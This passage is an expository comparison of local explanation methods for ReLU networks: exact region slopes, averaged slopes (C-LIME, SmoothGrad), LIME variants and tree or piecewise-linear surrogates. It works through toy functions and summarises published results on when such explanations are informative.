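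Opposite slopes cancel in the average for both functions. In the zigzag they also cancel along any long enough change in t, so the output stays within 0.25 of the line t + 0.25. In |t|, a single change in t covers both slopes equally only if it starts and ends at the same distance from zero on opposite sides. When opposite slopes cancel in an average, the average is misleading unless they also cancel along the individual changes that the user has in mind.

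### When a slope tells the user anything

Günther and colleagues approach the question through what a user can learn about the network. They start from F, the set of all functions that the user considers possible. The prediction at the explained input x₀ leaves only the functions with that value there, a set they call F_predict. The explanation leaves a smaller set, F_explain, whose members have the same value and would also receive the same explanation. An explanation is informative if

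R(F_explain) < R(F_predict),

where R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, we draw n inputs and label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. We then choose the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best, as measured by the average of label times output. R is the expected value of this best average over repeated draws.

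The definition requires an explanation to do more than rule something out. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere. Reporting a zero gradient at x₀ rules out the trees that split exactly there, but the remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set did.

Exact gradients fail this test on large sets of functions. If a differentiable function g has the right value at x₀ and fits the random labels, we can alter it inside a tiny ball around x₀ to give it the required gradient. The ball almost certainly contains none of the n inputs, so the altered function fits the labels just as well. The same argument works for ReLU networks of unlimited size, because they can have any slopes in a tiny region around x₀.

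Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions that stay within a small distance ε of a linear function but have steep ripples. The zigzag fits this description except that its kinks make it non-differentiable. Limiting the steepness is not enough to make gradients informative, and their positive result also limits how fast the gradient can change. That excludes every ReLU network whose function has a kink.

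This example favours averaging, although they do not draw that conclusion. Suppose the network stays within ε of a linear function with slopes w. The ripples can shift C-LIME's slopes b only through their covariance with the samples, so with unlimited samples

‖b − w‖ ≤ √(2/π) · ε/σ.

For the zigzag, ε is 0.25, so at σ = 1 the averaged slope must lie within 0.20 of the trend, whereas the exact slopes differ from it by 5. A user who knows that the ripples are small learns a lot from the averaged slope and almost nothing from the exact slope.

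Another of their results favours the region map. The gradient is informative if the user knows where the pieces of a piecewise linear function begin and end, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the function throughout one piece. Supplying the region's inequalities with the map has the same effect, since all functions that fit the explanation are then identical inside the region and none can be chosen to fit random labels there. OpenBox supplies these inequalities, so it is informative even to a user who knows only that the model is a ReLU network. OpenAPI returns the same slopes without the inequalities, so it is not informative to that user.

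Günther and colleagues prove no theorem about LIME or SmoothGrad. They describe LIME as an approximation of the gradient, which is accurate for C-LIME with a small σ but not for LIME's default version for tabular data. They also expect many of their results to hold for smoothed gradients if the smoothing covers only a small neighbourhood.

Averaging over a wider range does not guarantee an informative explanation either. SHAP averages over large parts of the input space, yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A tree can fit the random labels in tiny boxes and take values elsewhere that restore the required averages. The same construction makes the averaged slope uninformative when the set of possible networks is unlimited.

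The paper therefore favours neither side. A bare list of slopes can be uninformative whether they are exact or averaged, and either background knowledge or a guarantee about a neighbourhood makes it informative. Günther and colleagues suggest guaranteeing that the gradients at any two inputs within a radius r differ by at most δ times the distance between those inputs. The example network's gradient is constant within a radius of 0.5 around (1, 0.5). A provider of C-LIME could instead guarantee a maximum error for the line within some radius.

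Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that an explanation should only give the reasons for one prediction, not help the user reconstruct the function. Defenders of exact maps could raise the same objection. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods examine the function beyond the explained input anyway, and that it is hard to judge a method if each explanation is considered separately. They also acknowledge that the definition gives only a yes or a no, so an explanation that counts as informative might still reveal very little.

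They conclude that current local explanations are hardly suitable for auditing or for the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation.

### Reporting the spread of the slopes

A simple way to expose cancellation is to report how much the slopes vary as well as their mean. If region r has the slope Aᵣⱼ for feature j and contains a sample with probability Pᵣ, the variance of the slope is

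Σᵣ Pᵣ(Aᵣⱼ − bⱼ)²,

where bⱼ is the averaged slope. SmoothGrad already computes the gradient at every sample, so the standard deviation takes almost no extra work. C-LIME sees only outputs and would need additional queries near each sample to estimate the slopes.

These are the results at σ = 1 when only the named feature varies:

| Function and input | Mean slope | Standard deviation of the slopes | R² of the fitted line |
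|---|---|---|---|
| \|t\| at t = 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Zigzag at t = 0.05 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| Example network at (1, 0.5), x₁ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Example network at (1, 0.5), x₂ | −0.23 | 1.25 | 0.12 |

If the network ignores a feature, that feature's slope has a mean and a standard deviation of zero across regions. For |t|, the mean slope is close to zero but the standard deviation is 1, so the user can see that strong effects have cancelled.

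The spread does not show whether the cancellation matters. The zigzag has an even larger spread, yet its average is a good guide to long changes. R² separates the two cases. It is 0.98 for the zigzag, whose outputs stay close to a line, and 0.02 for |t|. The slope for x₂ in the example network has both a large spread and a low R², so a user should not rely on −0.23 alone.

R² can also be low because the network's output hardly changes with a feature, or only fluctuates slightly as the feature varies. In that case, the small variation in the sampled outputs shows that the linear fit is missing only small effects.

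The spread also affects which method to use for estimating the average. With 1,000 samples, SmoothGrad's mean for the zigzag varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.16, because the slopes it averages swing between 6 and −4. C-LIME's standard deviation is about 0.005, because it uses the outputs, which stay close to a straight line. This reverses SmoothGrad's advantage in the example network.

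### Merging the regions or listing them all

Merging small regions into larger neighbours, as Sudjianto and colleagues do, is one compromise between an exact map and an average. The result depends on the rule for choosing regions. A rule that merges only regions with similar slopes would leave the zigzag in pieces, since its slopes, 6 and −4, are far apart. A rule that merges regions whenever one line predicts their outputs to within 0.25 could replace the whole zigzag with the line t + 0.25. The same rule would not merge the two halves of |t| between −2 and 2, where even the best single line is wrong by up to 1. Merging by output error therefore gives the better result on both functions.

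Dethise and Canini list every region map over a chosen range of inputs instead of merging them. They describe the network with linear constraints and give each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A standard solver searches for an input in the range that satisfies the constraints, and the ReLU variables give that input's activation pattern. They then exclude that pattern and search again until no patterns remain. For each pattern, they compute the region map and the inequalities that bound the region.

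For the example network with x₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 1.5, the list has three entries, whose slopes for x₂ are 0, 1 and −2. A user can find the effect of any change within the range and calculate an average slope for any distribution of inputs in it. A user cannot recover the maps from an averaged slope, since many different sets of maps have the same average.

If such a list is short enough to compute and read, it is therefore better than either single explanation. Dethise and Canini intend it for small networks with understandable inputs and say it does not scale to large models such as image classifiers. They also concede that the raw coefficients do not show when several adjoining regions together behave almost linearly. This is the main complaint of those who favour averaging.

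Multiplying each slope by the feature's range, or by its standard deviation if the range is unknown, makes it easier to compare coefficients for features in different units, such as income in dollars and age in years. But the resulting weight can describe a change that extends outside the region. In the example, the middle region's slope of 1 for x₂, multiplied by the range of 2, gives a weight of 2. Yet the middle region covers only half of that range, and the output is the same at both ends of the full range.

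### Fitting a line to inputs with similar behaviour

MASALA, the method of Anwar and colleagues, chooses the neighbourhood from the model's behaviour instead of using a fixed width. For each feature separately, it fits a small weighted regression around each data point to estimate the local trend in the model's predictions. It then groups points that have similar trends, feature values and numbers of neighbours, and merges groups that are too small or too narrow. To explain an input, it fits a linear model to the data points that share the input's group for every feature.

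For |t|, this should separate the falling half from the rising half. For the zigzag, the result depends on how wide the small regressions are. If they cover several pieces, they will give the trend of 1 everywhere, and the method will put the whole zigzag in one group. The method can still hide opposite effects when features interact. If raising x₁ raises the output for half the data and lowers it for the other half, depending on x₂, a plot of the predictions against x₁ may show no trend.

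Anwar and colleagues tested MASALA against LIME and CHILLI, a variant of LIME that takes the training data into account when it draws samples. One model predicts how long turbofan engines will last, and the other predicts the air temperature at Heathrow Airport. They measured the average difference between the surrogate's prediction and the model's at the explained input, and the consistency of ten repeated explanations, where 1 is perfect:

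| Method and kernel width | Error, engines | Error, weather | Consistency, engines | Consistency, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 0.1 | 70.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| LIME, 1.0 | 66.95 | 4.66 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| CHILLI, 0.01 | 67.21 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| CHILLI, 1.0 | 60.53 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MASALA is perfectly consistent because it uses no random samples. It had the lowest error on the engine data, but LIME and CHILLI had lower errors on the weather data at their narrowest settings. The error measure favours narrow neighbourhoods because it is calculated only from the value at the explained input. A surrogate can match that value and still have useless slopes, as LIME's low consistency on the weather data suggests.

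The engine results are also hard to interpret. LIME's average error was exactly 70.84 at three of its four widths, so something other than the width probably determined its predictions. Neither experiment compares MASALA with exact region maps. The engine model is a gradient boosting model built from decision trees, and the weather model is a recurrent neural network whose activation function Anwar and colleagues do not specify.

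### Surrogates that can bend

If no linear model describes the neighbourhood well, a nonlinear surrogate can be fitted instead. In *Tilia*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replace LIME's linear model with a decision tree two to ten levels deep. They used it to explain random forests on eight tabular datasets with 21 classes in total. With LIME's sampling, the tree had a higher R² than the linear model in every class, by 0.32 on average. For one class of iris flowers, R² rose from 0.17 to 0.99. The tree also had a higher R² in every class with S-LIME's sampling. This S-LIME is a different method from the S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.

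The gain may be smaller for ReLU networks, because a tree surrogate has an advantage in explaining a random forest, which is an average of trees. Li and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that Tilia has the highest R² in all 21 classes. On the diabetes data, a linear surrogate with the CALIME sampling method reached 0.94, while Tilia's best result was 0.89. Stability across reruns improved less clearly, with Tilia more stable than LIME in 11 of 20 comparisons.

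Tilia also loses some of what the tree learned when it summarises the tree for the user. It scores each feature by how much it contributes to the tree's splits, and these scores are never negative. Li and colleagues add signs by making every score positive for the predicted class and negative for the others, so the explanation cannot show that a low debt ratio and a short credit history push an applicant's interest rate in opposite directions. For |t|, it would correctly show that t matters, but not how. For the zigzag, it would not show the upward trend.

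*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) softens the tree's abrupt splits. It fits an ordinary tree to the samples, converts it into a small neural network, and trains that network to match the explained model more closely. The paper reports that this method has consistently higher fidelity than traditional surrogates on several tabular datasets but needs more computation. The user still has to extract an explanation from the tree, either as the rules along a path or as a score for each feature.

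*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (2026) introduces PL-LIME, which gives each feature a piecewise linear effect anchored at the explained input. This is a smaller departure from LIME's linear surrogate, and it keeps the slopes and their signs. The paper reports higher fidelity and stability than LIME on synthetic and real data.

The simplest effect of this kind has one slope for increases in the feature and another for decreases. We can calculate both from C-LIME's samples. If only one feature varies and both lines must pass through the network's output at the explained input, each slope comes from a least-squares fit to the samples on one side. With unlimited Gaussian samples, the mean of the two slopes is exactly the averaged slope, because each side contributes half of the samples' variance. At σ = 1 this gives:

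| Function and input | Averaged slope | Slope for decreases | Slope for increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|t\| at t = 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.84 | 1.00 |
| Zigzag at t = 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Example network at (1, 0.5), x₂ | −0.23 | 0.38 | −0.85 |

A positive slope for decreases means the output falls as the feature falls. The two slopes show that |t| rises in both directions and that the zigzag has the same trend on both sides. In the example network, they show that the output tends to fall whichever way x₂ moves, which neither the exact slope of 1 nor the average of −0.23 shows. They still don't capture the small rise before x₂ reaches 1, because that bend is away from the explained input.
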